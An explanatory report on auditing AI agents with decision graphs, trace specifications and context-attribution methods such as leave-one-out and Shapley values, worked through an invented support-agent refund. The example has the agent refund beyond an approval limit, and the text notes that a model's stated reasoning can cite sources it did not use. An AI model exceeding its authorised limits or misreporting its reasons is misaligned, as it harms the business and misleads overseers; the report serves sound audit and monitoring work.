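# Decision graphs and token attribution for auditing AI applications: what they record and how useful they are

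## What are decision graphs and token attributions, and what would an auditor ask of them?

Decision graphs and token attributions are records that help people find out why an application built on a language model did what it did. A decision graph links the steps of one piece of work: the user's request, the calls to the model, the documents and tools used, and the final answer or action. A token attribution estimates how much each part of the input influenced a single output of the model. Engineers use these records for debugging, whereas an auditor would use them to convince someone else, after the fact, of what the application did and whether it should have done it. The auditor may be a compliance officer or an engineer who has to answer a complaint.

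### The basic terms, and an invented refund

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. At each point, it uses the preceding tokens to compute a probability for every possible next token. Researchers mostly work with the logarithm of this probability, the log-probability, which is zero for a token with probability 1 and more negative for less likely tokens. The log-probability of a sentence is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The model's context is everything it receives for one call (instructions, the user's request, documents, the results of earlier steps). A source is any part of the context that an analyst scores as one unit, such as a sentence or a document.

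An AI application is software that calls a language model and displays or acts on its output. In an agent, the model also chooses the next step, usually by writing a call to a tool such as a search engine or a payment system. The surrounding software carries out the call and adds the result to the model's context for the next round. Agents can now work alone for hours on tasks from debugging code to shopping, according to *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards agency NIST. A run is one execution of the application, from the request to the final output or action. A trace is the stored records of a run, in order.

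Suppose an online shop runs a support agent. A customer writes that a €180 coat arrived torn and asks for a refund. The agent searches the shop's documents and retrieves a policy page that allows refunds of up to €200 without approval. The shop has since lowered the limit to €100 but left the old page up. The agent reads the order, calls refund(180), and tells the customer the refund is done.

PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts a real dispute of this kind that was just as small. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer 812.02 Canadian dollars because the airline's chatbot had promised him a retroactive bereavement discount that did not exist. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. That chatbot made its policy up, whereas the shop's agent had a real page in its context. A customer could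 not tell which failure had occurred, but the shop can if it kept a record of what was in the model's context. It needs to know because fixing an old page in the search index is quite different from fixing a model that invents rules.

### What a decision graph looks like

A reader who opens the decision graph of the refund run would see something like the following, usually drawn as boxes and arrows.

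| Step | What the trace holds | Link to earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | The customer's message about the coat | None |
| 2. Model call | A search query for the refund policy | Had 1 in its context |
| 3. Search | The old policy page, limit €200 | Ran because of 2 |
| 4. Model call | A call to the order database | Had 1 and 3 in its context |
| 5. Order lookup | The order record, €180 paid | Ran because of 4 |
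| 6. Model call | refund(180) | Had 1, 3 and 5 in its context |
| 7. Refund | The payment system's confirmation | Ran because of 6 |
| 8. Model call | The message to the customer | Had 1, 3, 5 and 7 in its context |

The boxes are the nodes of the graph and the arrows are its links, or edges. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on the subject, sorts the nodes into artifacts and occurrences. Artifacts, such as the policy page and the order record, have content that can be compared with other content. Occurrences, such as the search and the refund, have an actor and a time interval. Each link has a type. In the review tool from *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026), built for coding and data-analysis agents, the types include "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can start at a final claim and follow the links back to the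 file or command output behind it. In the refund run, a reviewer looking for a "checked by" link between the refund and a validation step would find none.

The two kinds of link in the table deserve different amounts of trust. The search certainly depended on the model's output, because the software runs a search when that output contains a search call. The link "had 3 in its context" is much weaker. It means only that the policy page was available to the model when it produced refund(180), and the page may have made no difference. Vendors tend to blur this distinction. WhyOps, whose monitoring product has a feature named "Decision Graph", promises in its documentation that a graph shows causality "immediately", and explains the solid lines as chronological and causal flow. That is correct for a tool call that follows the model's request for it, but nobody can tell from the graph whether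 the policy page affected the refund. Wang and colleagues don't count order in time as a relation. They give each step a timestamp and add a link only where there is some further ground for one.

A decision graph in this sense records a run that has already begun, and usually one that has ended. Developers also draw graphs beforehand to set which steps an application may take and in what order. Kim and colleagues distinguish their own graphs from these "orchestration" graphs for that reason. The shop's design might contain a box for a manager's approval of larger refunds, but the recorded graph has no such box because the step never took place. An auditor would learn a good deal by comparing the two. Cloud providers have begun to offer recorded graphs too. Google's *Trace AI Agent Decisions with BigQuery Graph*, a tutorial for developers, shows how to turn an agent's raw event logs into a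 graph. It mentions loan applications and access requests as decisions an organisation must be able to explain, although the data in its examples are synthetic.

### What a token attribution looks like

Attribution methods quantify how much input tokens contribute to generated outputs (Pramanik and Bastian, 2026, *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*). Most readers see these scores as colours. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) presents an interactive heatmap that relates the tokens of the prompt to the tokens of the response, with a short text that identifies the most influential inputs and the most affected outputs. A long context has too many token scores to take in, so it is easier to use one score per source, such as the policy page, the order record or the customer's message.

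The number's meaning depends on the method. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses a common idea, comparing the probability of a response given the full prompt with its probability when the value of one prompt token is left open. The same comparison works for a whole source. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model gave refund(180) a log-probability of −0.2, or a probability of about 82%, with the policy page in its context. An analyst removes the page and has the model score the same call again, and the log-probability falls to −3.0, or about 5%. The page's score is the difference, 2.8, which means the page made this call about 16 times as likely. If the order record scores 0.6 by the same procedure and the customer's message 0.4, the analyst has some reason to look at the policy page first.

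The score covers only one output of one model call, here step 6, so an analyst who wants to know why the agent searched for a policy has to score step 2 separately. The analyst also can't tell from a high score that the page was out of date, because a current page with the same wording would have had the same effect on the model.

The name "token attribution" causes confusion because neighbouring fields use similar terms for other things. In finance departments, it means working out who should pay for the tokens used, so an auditor who asks a supplier for "token attribution" may receive a cost report. Model providers bill by the token, and their invoices break usage down at most by access key, project or workspace. The FinOps Foundation's *Managing AI Token Costs from Direct Model Provider APIs* therefore advises companies on how to allocate the spending to teams and applications.

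The "attribution graphs" of interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a model, are easy to confuse with decision graphs and token attributions because their name combines the two terms. *Circuit Tracing* introduced the method, which replaces parts of a language model with a more interpretable component trained to approximate them, then traces individual computational steps through this replacement for a given prompt. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the resulting graphs as partially revealing the steps a model took internally to decide on an output. In the refund run, such a graph would describe part of what went on inside step 6, whereas a decision graph, whose nodes are the steps of the run, would show step 6 as a single node.

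### Five questions an auditor could ask

"Why did the agent refund €180?" sounds like one question. It covers at least five, and an answer to any one of them can be correct while the others remain open:

- What happened?
- What influenced the output?
- What evidence supports it?
- Was it permitted?
- How did the model reach it?

To establish what happened, an auditor needs a record of the agent's actions, such as which page it retrieved and when, what amount it passed to the refund tool, and whether the payment system confirmed the refund. A decision graph is the natural tool for this, but only if the application saved enough detail. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows a database call without the query or the data that came back, so nobody can reconstruct the call. Similarly, the shop couldn't reconstruct a refund from a trace that left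 out the amount.

To find out whether the policy page influenced the model, an auditor has to ask whether the model would still have produced refund(180) if the page had been missing or had shown the right limit. It might have, because the customer's message could have been enough, or the model could have a habit of granting refunds. Token attribution tries to answer this question. More detailed logging can't, because a log records only the run that took place. Wang and colleagues argue that an organisation that wants to know what its agent's actions depended on should keep its log at the level of steps and spend its budget on being able to rerun those steps under altered conditions, because a finer log would still lack the missing information.

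To assess evidence, the auditor compares what the agent did or claimed with the available documents and data, and judges whether they support it. The payment system's confirmation is good evidence for the message that the refund is done. The policy page as written supported the refund itself until the shop changed the limit, which someone can discover only by knowing which version of the policy is in force. Evidence is different from influence. A false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it, as Wang and colleagues point out, and a document can fully support an answer that the model would have given without it. In LEDGER, a second model judges support when it draws the "supports" links, so Kim and colleagues describe this part of the graph as an interpretation, unlike the records underneath.

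Whether the refund was permitted depends on the shop's rules on the day, not on any influence score. The limit was €100, so a refund of €180 needed approval. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, illustrate the difference between influence and authority with a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice without giving her account number. The number must come from a banking tool and must influence the transfer, but the user, not the tool, chose Alice. If the shop's trace has no field for approvals, then however many events it contains, an auditor cannot tell whether nobody approved the refund or nobody recorded the approval. Nian and colleagues treat "undecidable from the record" as a third possible verdict on a rule, beside "comply" and "violate".

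How the model reached its output depends on the computation inside step 6. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the shop's trace might include the model's statement that the refund is under €200 and needs no approval. That statement may well be accurate, but it is model output, like the refund call itself, and a model can cite a passage it did not use or act on one it never mentions. Wang and colleagues class such statements with an agent's other reports about itself, which they rank below links that the software recorded directly.

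Nian and colleagues ask a different set of five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. They deliberately leave out the model's internal computation because they want to record the actions that matter to a policy, not every internal state of the model. The two questions they add, about responsibility and the trustworthiness of evidence, matter to any audit. Whoever left the old page in the index may be responsible for the refund, and a trace that someone could have edited is weak support for an answer to any of the earlier five questions.

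### Media buying and hiring

Companies already keep such records, and the people who use them do run the questions together. The advertising agency Rise has been testing agents that buy media space for a supermarket client since June 2026, according to Digiday's *Media agencies build audit tools to prevent AI agents from overcharging*, published that September. Rise uses an audit log from the advertising technology firm PubMatic, which stores every change an agent makes, with a timestamp, the details of the change and how the agent made it. Klaudia Smykowska, a group director at Rise, wants to be able to "reconstruct what happened and why", including the agent's thought process. The log is a sound basis for reconstructing what happened, but it does not contain the reasons, and an explanation written by a model would be more model output. The log also does not show how many tokens a given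 path used, so Rise cannot get token attribution in the accountants' sense from it either.

In hiring, a person often makes the final decision, which complicates the record. TechTarget describes recruiting software that conducts interviews, summarises the transcripts and scores assessments. A recruiter then decides which candidates advance. An ordinary audit trail shows that the software made a recommendation and that somebody approved it. A "decision trail", as TechTarget calls it, would also have to show which evidence was available, what the summary left out, what the recruiter saw, and what the recruiter accepted or questioned. A decision graph can hold the transcript and the summary, and an attribution can estimate which of the candidate's answers shaped the score. The recruiter's part happens outside the model's context, so it enters the record only if the employer's software stores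 what was on the screen and what the recruiter did with it.

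## How is a decision graph recorded, and what does it contain?

Software inside or beside an AI application records each step, and a second program later joins the records into a decision graph. The shop in the refund example would have to choose what to record before the complaint arrived, because the second program can build the graph only from saved records.

### Capturing the steps

Developers often record steps with a wrapper, which is code that replaces a library function, calls the original, and saves the input, the output and the time taken. Frameworks for building agents can notify other code when a step starts or ends. According to TruLens' *Semantic Conventions*, the wrappers in TruLens, an open-source tool for evaluating AI applications, turn such notifications into records. Developers must add their own recording code for any operation the framework doesn't expose. For example,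 if the shop's developers had written their own function to look up orders, the wrapper could miss it.

The open-source tool auditable wraps the steps of applications built on LangGraph, a framework in which steps share a common store of data. It records which parts of the store each step reads and writes. If one step writes the order record and another reads it, the tool links the two. That link is an observation, but it means only that the second step received the order record. (The tool calls its graph a "decision graph" too, and uses the name even for plans that it checks before a run.)

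A company can also capture model calls from outside the application, using middleware that forwards each request to the model's provider and passes the response back. This middleware cannot observe what a tool does. In the refund run, it would record refund(180) as the model's output and the payment confirmation as part of the next call's context, but not what the payment system did in between. The middleware's settings also affect how many steps appear. According to LiteLLM's *OpenTelemetry v1*, since version 1.81.0 the LiteLLM proxy has by default merged its separate record of a model request into the parent record. An auditor comparing graphs from before and after that update could mistake the missing node for a change in the agent's behaviour.

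Some agents offer lifecycle hooks, fixed points at which they run user-supplied code. For their review tool LEDGER, Kim and colleagues use six hooks in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent: session start, new user prompt, before a tool call, after a tool call, permission request, and stop. The permission hook would interest an auditor most, because it marks where the agent asked for approval. Hooks can miss some tools, so Kim and colleagues also copy the full session transcript and rely on that copy to reconstruct the session.

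### From spans to a graph

Most tools store each step as a span, an entry with a name, a start time, an end time and any other fields the developer chose to save. As the examples in Arize's *Traces* show, every span in a run has the same trace ID. Each span also has its own ID and, except for the first, the ID of its parent, the span that contains it. Arize, which sells monitoring software for AI applications, publishes OpenInference, a specification for recording those applications. OpenInference labels spans by kind, such as agent, model call, retriever, tool or guardrail.

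Five spans from the refund run might look like this, with shortened IDs and invented times. The numbers match the steps in the earlier table, but the search query and the order lookup are left out.

| Span | Parent | Kind | Start | Saved content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | None | Agent | 10:02:00 | The customer's message |
| s3 | s0 | Retriever | 10:02:02 | Result: the old policy page, limit €200 |
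| s6 | s0 | Model call | 10:02:05 | Context: message, policy page, order record. Output: refund(180), with call ID c9 |
| s7 | s0 | Tool | 10:02:06 | Call ID c9, amount 180. Result: confirmation |
| s8 | s0 | Model call | 10:02:07 | Context: as in s6, plus the result of c9. Output: reply to the customer |

The last four spans all have the same parent. Real traces also have this structure. In the coding-assistant trace in OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, for example, all the model calls and tool calls are children of one agent span. A program that drew only the parent links would produce a star, with the agent in the middle and the other steps around it. The star would have no link between the model call s6 and the refund s7.

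To get a decision graph, the program has to use the saved content. The call ID c9 occurs in the output of s6 and again in s7, so s7 carried out the call that s6 requested. The confirmation then turns up under c9 in the context of s8. The policy page exists in the records only as text inside s3 and s6 (and s8), and the program gives it a node of its own. The main links it can draw are these:

```
customer's message  ->  s6 model call
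s3 search           ->  policy page     ->  s6 model call
s6 model call       ->  refund(180)     ->  s7 refund tool
s7 refund tool      ->  confirmation    ->  s8 model call
s8 model call       ->  reply to customer
```

Some products instead take the links from information supplied by the application. Grafana's *Instrument agent dependencies and workflows* describes a "Dependencies" view in which each node is a model call and the links come from parent IDs that the application sends. If it sends none, the calls appear as unconnected nodes. A second view, "Workflow", adds steps such as retrieval and validation, whose parents the developer or the framework also supplies. Arize builds its agent graph from similar fields and calls it a "logical flow map" as opposed to a detailed trace. A link in these graphs may mean only that a developer declared one step to be the parent of another, so an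 auditor should find out how the links were produced before drawing conclusions from them.

### What the two main specifications save by default

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that maintains common formats for monitoring software. Its conventions for generative AI fix the names of the fields in a span, so that one company's tools can read another's traces. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires every model-call span to name the operation and the provider. It also recommends fields such as the number of input and output tokens, the model that responded, the reason it stopped, and settings like temperature, which controls how random the output is. For a retrieval, each document entry should have at least an ID and a relevance score. For a tool call, it recommends recording the tool's name and the call ID.

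None of these fields holds the text that the model read or wrote. Under the conventions, the software saves system instructions, input and output messages, tool arguments and tool results only if someone opts in. OpenTelemetry's stated reasons are that such content is often sensitive and large.

Under these defaults the shop would know that a model call started at 10:02:05, that it ended in a request for a tool, and that a tool named "refund" ran a second later. It would not have the €180, the policy page's text or the reply to the customer. The graph would also lose links. The tool's span would still have the call ID c9, but the defaults leave out the model's output message, which contains the matching ID. A program could then match the two spans only by their timing, which is safe enough with a single refund but unreliable when an agent runs several tools at once.

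For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere, with separate access controls, and saving a reference to it in the span. Its conventions do not yet define a standard format for that reference, and they allow the code that uploads the content to modify it first. Teams that use this method should therefore document where the references lead and whether anything removes or rewrites text before it is stored.

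OpenInference does the opposite and records content by default. Arize lists switches that hide inputs, outputs, prompts and other content, and all of them are off unless the developer turns them on. A newer copy of Arize's settings adds a switch for hiding the tool definitions given to the model, which is also off by default. The refund records would therefore contain the €180 and the policy page unless the shop chose to hide them. When a developer hides something, the software writes "REDACTED" in its place, so an auditor can tell hidden content from a field that was empty to begin with.

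The field names are not settled. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* announces that the generative AI conventions now have their own repository and that the project no longer maintains the old pages. The vendor TrueFoundry (2026) reported that on 21 August the new repository still had the status "Development" and no official release. OpenTelemetry had also said that existing recording libraries using version 1.36.0 or earlier of the conventions should not change the version they produce by default. Two applications can therefore both follow OpenTelemetry but use different field names.

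Coding assistants also vary in what they export, so an auditor can infer very little about what an application's records contain from its use of OpenTelemetry alone. According to OpenTelemetry, VS Code Copilot produces traces, metrics and events, Codex produces log events and metrics, and Claude Code's support for traces is in beta. Copilot leaves out prompts and tool arguments unless the user changes a setting.

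### What the links can mean

Computer scientists call a record of where something came from its provenance. The World Wide Web Consortium's 2013 standard for provenance, PROV, has three basic types. Entities are things such as documents and data, activities are what happens to them, and agents are the people, organisations or programs responsible. In the refund run, the policy page is an entity, the search is an activity, and the shop and its software are both agents. ("Agent" is much broader here than in "AI agent".) PROV also has links, which record, for example, that an activity used or generated an entity, or that one entity derives from another.

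*PROV-AGENT* (2025), from a team at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, extends PROV to agents in scientific workflows. The team was concerned that errors spread when one agent's output becomes another's input. PROV-AGENT links prompts, responses and decisions to the rest of the workflow and its later results. It captures these using the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models with tools and data. The team tested the system on a workflow that ran across several facilities, on hardware ranging from small devices to supercomputers, and used it to answer questions about where results came from and how reliable the agents were.

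PROV records how things came about but not how their contents relate, so it has no link for "this document supports that claim". Wang and colleagues extend it to nine types of link. They also classify each link by whether the software recorded it, a person or a model inferred it later, or the agent merely declared it. The table applies their types to the refund run.

| Link | Example | How one obtains it |
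|---|---|---|
| Use | The model call had the policy page in its context | Recorded |
| Generate | The payment tool produced the confirmation | Recorded |
| Trigger | The refund ran because the model requested it | Recorded if the software starts the step in response to an event, otherwise inferred |
| Update | The order's status changed from "paid" to "refunded" | Recorded if the store keeps versions, otherwise inferred |
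| Depend-on | Without the policy page, the model would have asked for a different amount | Inferred by rerunning or a similar test |
| Derive | The 180 in the refund call comes from the order record | Inferred from the contents, or declared by the agent |
| Support | The confirmation is good evidence for the reply | Judged by a person or model, or declared by the agent |
| Contradict | One policy page gives a limit of €200 and another €100 | Judged or declared in the same way |
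| Invalidate | A notice that the order is already refunded rules out a planned second refund | Judged or declared in the same way |

Only the first two types are always recorded. If a graph draws all nine types with the same arrow, readers can't tell a logged fact from a model's opinion, and Wang and colleagues argue against giving such a graph a single accuracy figure. Keeping the origins separate also helps reviewers identify citation errors. When an agent cites a document, the citation is a declared Support link. If a reviewer reads the document and disagrees that it supports the claim, the graph has a declared link with no matching judged link.

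These definitions are clear, but they depend on a judgement about when each one applies. Support, for instance, holds when one text strengthens the case for another beyond a threshold that whoever labels the graph must set in advance. The nine types have also rarely been tested together. None of the 26 benchmarks and datasets that Wang and colleagues catalogued evaluates the complete chain of links.

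### The execution graph and the evidence view

Wang and colleagues call a graph with every type of link "execution provenance". A reviewer who only wants to check the grounds for an answer can reduce it to a smaller graph, the evidence view, which keeps only the Support, Contradict, Invalidate and Derive links. Dropping the other five types also removes most of the steps, leaving mainly documents, data and claims. A step stays only if some evidence supports it or rules it out. The view also omits details such as who carried out a step, how long it took, how many retries it needed and what permissions applied.

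The evidence view also adds "candidate" links. A candidate link joins a document to a claim when the document went into a step and the claim came out of it, directly or through further steps, but nobody has judged whether the document supports the claim. The link means that content from the document could have reached the claim. In the refund run, the policy page gets a candidate link to the reply because the model call s8 had the page in its context. If the shop later finds that the page was out of date, it can follow the page's candidate links to every reply that may have repeated the old limit, though some of those replies will have nothing to do with the limit.

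Wang and colleagues work through an example with 20 links. The evidence view keeps seven, drops 13 and adds four candidates. One candidate runs from a memory item, which new evidence has contradicted, to the agent's final answer, so the reviewer can see that a discredited fact may have reached the answer. The 13 dropped links include the one showing that a tool call depended on a particular parameter, which someone would need when investigating whether a document had manipulated the call.

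Different runs can have the same evidence view, for instance when two agents reach the same claims from the same documents through different tool calls. The execution graph therefore can't be reconstructed from the evidence view. Anyone can compute the evidence view from the execution graph, so an organisation that can keep only one of them should keep the execution graph.

### LEDGER: a model builds the graph

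Adding a run's Support links requires reading its contents, which can be lengthy for a long session. LEDGER uses a language model for this. Kim and colleagues run LEDGER alongside an unmodified Codex session, and it builds the graph in three layers.

The bottom layer consists of Trace Records, which are messages, tool calls, results, timings and file references. A parser produces them from the session transcript by fixed rules, so the same transcript always yields the same records. Each record points to its place in the transcript. If the parser does not recognise a row, it notes this rather than silently dropping the row.

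A separate model, the "tracer agent", reads these records and builds everything above them. It groups closely related records into Evidence Nodes, such as a command together with its output. An Evidence Node can also stand for an object that a reviewer can open, such as a file, a table or a plot. Evidence Nodes then go into Workflow Nodes, which represent phases of the work. A phase can set the context, plan, inspect, execute, validate or make a claim. The tracer also draws the links, which have six types:

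- **Frames:** a requirement, constraint or plan sets the context for later work.
- **Uses:** a piece of work takes a file or other resource as input.
- **Produces:** a piece of work creates or changes something.
- **Informs:** a result shapes a later analysis, plan or action.
- **Checked by:** a later validation step checks a change or result.
- **Supports:** evidence justifies a claim or a choice.

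In their first case study, Kim and colleagues had Codex, running GPT-5.5, clean a file of hourly air-quality readings and find the typical daily pattern of each pollutant. The agent's first script failed because it needed a software package that was not installed. The graph linked the failed command to the repairs and the successful rerun. A reviewer could trace the final claim back to the report, the tables and the plot, and then to the commands that had produced or checked them. A table of missing values appeared beside the results, which matters because mishandling them would change the hourly averages.

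In the second, more instructive case study, the agent had to write a function that finds a shortest path through given points in a given order, and add it to NetworkX, a Python library for working with graphs. The first version passed its tests. The agent then looked at how the library's existing functions handle points that don't exist, added a guard for that case, wrote another test and ran the tests again. The decision graph records these two stages separately, so a reviewer can see which test covered which behaviour. This is an advantage over reading the finished code, where both stages appear as one function with one passing test run, although a patient reader could find the same information in the transcript.

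These are two demonstrations on tasks that Kim and colleagues chose themselves. They did not ask reviewers to audit sessions with and without the graph, so nobody knows whether it helps people find more errors, or the same errors faster. They also did not test whether the tracer builds the same graph when it reads the same session twice, but propose this as future work. They acknowledge that its groupings and links can be "incomplete, unstable, or wrong". A missing "checked by" link may mean that the agent ran no check or that the tracer missed it. For this reason, the dashboard includes the tracer's logs and the underlying records, which a reviewer should open before relying on a link.

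### The Log is the Agent: the software computes the graph

The instability that worries Kim and colleagues arises because the graph is made after the run and a model has to interpret the records. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system in which the graph is part of the application from the start. Its software records events in an append-only log, where existing entries never change, and computes the graph from that log. The graph is the application's working state. Small components react to changes in the graph, call a model or a tool if necessary, and write the results to the log as new events.

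Each event has an ID, a type, some content, a timestamp, the name of whatever produced it and, where it applies, a "caused_by" pointer to an earlier event. In the refund run, the confirmation event would lead back to the model's request for refund(180), and that request would lead back to the event that triggered the model call, so nobody would have to match call IDs afterwards.

Models often give different outputs for the same input, so Nakajima's software saves every response under a hash of the full request, a short code computed from its text and settings. When someone replays the log, the software uses the saved response instead of calling the model again. A strict mode reruns the components, compares the new events with the old ones and reports the first difference. Two auditors with the same log will therefore get the same graph, but they will not learn whether the model would ask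 for refund(180) again, because the replay only returns the original answer.

The worked example is research on three companies for an investor. The run has 671 events, including 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and yields a graph with 93 objects and 76 relations. Each claim in the graph links to the model request that produced it. Nakajima compares ActiveGraph with other designs and rates its provenance as "total". The rating is fair if the question is which step created an object, but too strong if the question is why, since "caused_by" records only which event set off a component (Trigger in Wang and colleagues' terms). The links between claims and their evidence also come from a component that relies on a model, and storing them in an append-only log does not make them more likely to be correct.

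ActiveGraph takes more work to adopt than LEDGER. Developers have to write the application for ActiveGraph and follow its rules, such as never reading the clock directly, and violations are detected only at replay. It has no checkpoints yet, so even a log of a million events must be replayed in full. Nakajima reports no large-scale evaluation of how well agents perform on it. A team that already has a working support agent would more realistically add spans to that agent than rewrite it for ActiveGraph. Starting from the log makes much more sense for a new agent that will move money.

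### Steps without a record and words the model never wrote

With every method so far, the graph contains only the steps that someone recorded. Wrappers miss functions that the framework does not expose, and OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add spans by hand for tools that their own code runs. Suppose the shop's search function found both the old and the new policy page, but a filter inside the function discarded the new one. If the developers recorded only the function's final result, the graph would contain a search and the old page. An auditor would reasonably conclude that the new page was missing from the index, and the shop would try to repair the index instead of the filter. Monitoring systems may also keep only a sample of their traces to save money, so a disputed run may have no graph.

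Better instrumentation can fix those gaps, but it cannot record alternatives the model never generated. The graph contains one output for step 6, refund(180). If the model wrote reasoning text that mentioned asking a manager, and the application saved it, the graph can include that text. Most applications request only one response to each prompt, but if this one had requested several, it could have saved them all, and OpenTelemetry has a field for the number requested. In the invented figures from the earlier attribution example, refund(180) had a probability of about 82%, which leaves about 18% for everything else the model might have produced, perhaps including a request for approval. The shop could rerun the step many times to see some of those other outputs, but they would be new outputs that were not part of the original run.

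## How is the influence of each token calculated?

A decision graph can show that the policy page was available to the model, but not whether it affected the output. To find out, an analyst can remove the page and have the model score the same output again, as in the earlier example. Most attribution methods either do this directly or try to predict the result with less computation.

### What a score should measure

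An analyst divides the context C into n sources. An attribution method then gives each source a number that should reflect its effect on log p(R | C), the log-probability of an output R that the model has already produced, given C. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) named this task "context attribution", and *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) defines it in nearly the same way. R can be a whole response or part of one. For example, to score only the amount in refund(180), the analyst treats "refund(" as given and measures the log-probability of "180".

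A token's probability is not an attribution. A log-probability of −0.2 for refund(180) means the call was likely, but the shop can't tell from that number whether the policy page, the order record or the model's training made it likely. A display that colours output tokens by probability can look just like an attribution heatmap, so an auditor should check what the colours show.

The citations a model writes are meant to identify sources that support its statements, not sources that influenced them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the search for supporting sources "corroborative" attribution, and their own search for the sources that caused a statement "contributive" attribution. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, corroborative attribution may find nothing, but contributive attribution should find the misread sentence.

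An auditor can use influence to decide which sources to check for evidence supporting an answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had the model Llama-3-8B judge its own answers to questions from two datasets. When they showed it only the most influential sources, its judgements predicted which answers were correct much better than when they showed it the whole context.

### Leave-one-out: remove a source and score the same output again

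The most direct method removes one source at a time. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write the leave-one-out score of source i as

```
score(i) = log p(R | C) − log p(R | C without source i)
```

The table applies this formula to refund(180). Its invented figures replace those in the earlier example, and the order record now has the most influence.

| Context | Log-probability of refund(180) | Probability | Score of the missing source |
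|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | −0.2 | 82% | |
| Without the order record | −5.2 | 0.6% | 5 |
| Without the policy page | −3.2 | 4% | 3 |
| Without the customer's message | −1.2 | 30% | 1 |

Given everything else in the context, the order record made the call about 150 times as likely (e⁵), the policy page about 20 times and the customer's message 2.7 times. A model that rarely refunds an order it has not looked up would produce scores like these. Scores can also be negative. If the context had included the shop's current page, with its €100 limit, that page would probably have made refund(180) less likely.

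With n sources, the model has to process the output n + 1 times. It doesn't generate anything new, but for a long context the scores can still take far more computation than the original answer. To reduce the work, Liu and colleagues reuse the computation for the part of the context before the removed source and use a smaller model from the same family in place of the large one. They also score whole paragraphs first and then only the sentences in the highest-scoring paragraphs. This last shortcut relies on a paragraph's score being close to the sum of its sentences' scores, which was true in their test on a question-answering dataset (correlation 0.97). *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few model calls can approximate all the leave-one-out scores at once with a mathematical guarantee.

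The score also depends on what replaces the removed source. ContextCite deletes the source's text, though Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention that one could insert a placeholder instead. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* averages over every token that could have been in that position, giving more weight to those that fit the rest of the prompt. A negative score means that the response would have been more likely, on average, with a different token there. In one example, a small Llama model gave a muddled answer to a prompt that began with the word "Passage", and the second half of that word had a negative score. When the researchers changed "Passage" to "Sentence", the answer became more coherent.

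In the refund example, what the score measures depends on what the analyst changes. Deleting the policy page tests what the model would have done without any policy. Changing "€200" to "€100" on the page tests what it would have done with the current policy, which is what the shop wants to know after a wrong refund. The formula is the same in both cases, but the scores could be very different, so an audit report should state exactly what the analyst changed.

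### Two copies of the policy page

Leave-one-out fails when sources repeat each other. Suppose the search had returned the old policy page twice, once from the help centre and once as a PDF. If the analyst removes one copy, the model still has the other, and the log-probability stays at −0.2. Both copies therefore score 0, which would wrongly suggest that the policy had no effect. Removing both copies would lower the log-probability to −3.2. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the same failure in systems of several agents. When the researchers gave every agent an identical clone, leave-one-out assigned no credit to any agent.

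Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing a group's gains among its members, deal with this by testing each source in many different contexts. Let v(S) be the log-probability of the output when the context contains only the sources in the set S. The Shapley value of source i is

```
φ(i) = Σ  [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

summed over every set S of sources that does not contain i
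```

The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the sources in which exactly the sources in the set S come before i. The second is the gain from adding source i to S. So φ(i) is the average gain from adding source i when the sources are added to an empty context one by one in random order.

Suppose for simplicity that, in the refund example, the order record always adds 5, the customer's message always adds 1, and the policy adds 3 if at least one copy is present. In half of the orderings, the help-centre copy enters before the PDF and adds 3. In the other half, it enters after the PDF and adds nothing. Its average is therefore 1.5, as is the PDF's. The four scores of 5, 1, 1.5 and 1.5 sum to 9, which is the difference between the log-probability with every source (−0.2) and with none (−9.2). *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) notes that Shapley values always add up in this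 way, but the leave-one-out scores in this example sum to only 6.

A developer who shortened the context by dropping every source with a leave-one-out score of 0 would delete both copies and lose the policy. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), a paper on selecting which passages to keep in a context, compares the two kinds of score and gives an example where leave-one-out fails on redundant passages.

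Shapley values can also be ambiguous. If the policy spans two pages and the model needs both before the policy adds its 3, removing either page loses the full 3, so leave-one-out gives each page a score of 3. The Shapley values are 1.5 and 1.5, the same as for the two copies. An auditor who has only Shapley values therefore can't tell two sources that are each sufficient from two that are both necessary. Leave-one-out does separate these cases, because it scores each copy 0 and each page 3. The check that needs the least computation is to remove the two suspect sources together and see what happens.

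An exact calculation needs v(S) for every possible set of sources. Four sources have 16 possible sets, but a context of 98 sentences has about 3 × 10²⁹, so in practice analysts estimate the values from a sample of sets. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* uses an estimator for which the required sample grows only slightly faster than the number of sources.

### TokenShapley: exact values for a different question

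*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids sampling by choosing a simpler v. Its software stores a numerical encoding of the words before each token in the context. To explain an output token such as "180", it encodes the text leading up to that token and finds the most similar stored entries. v is 1 if the tokens attached to those entries predict "180", and 0 otherwise. Known algorithms compute exact Shapley values for this kind of lookup in time that grows at most with the square of the number of tokens.

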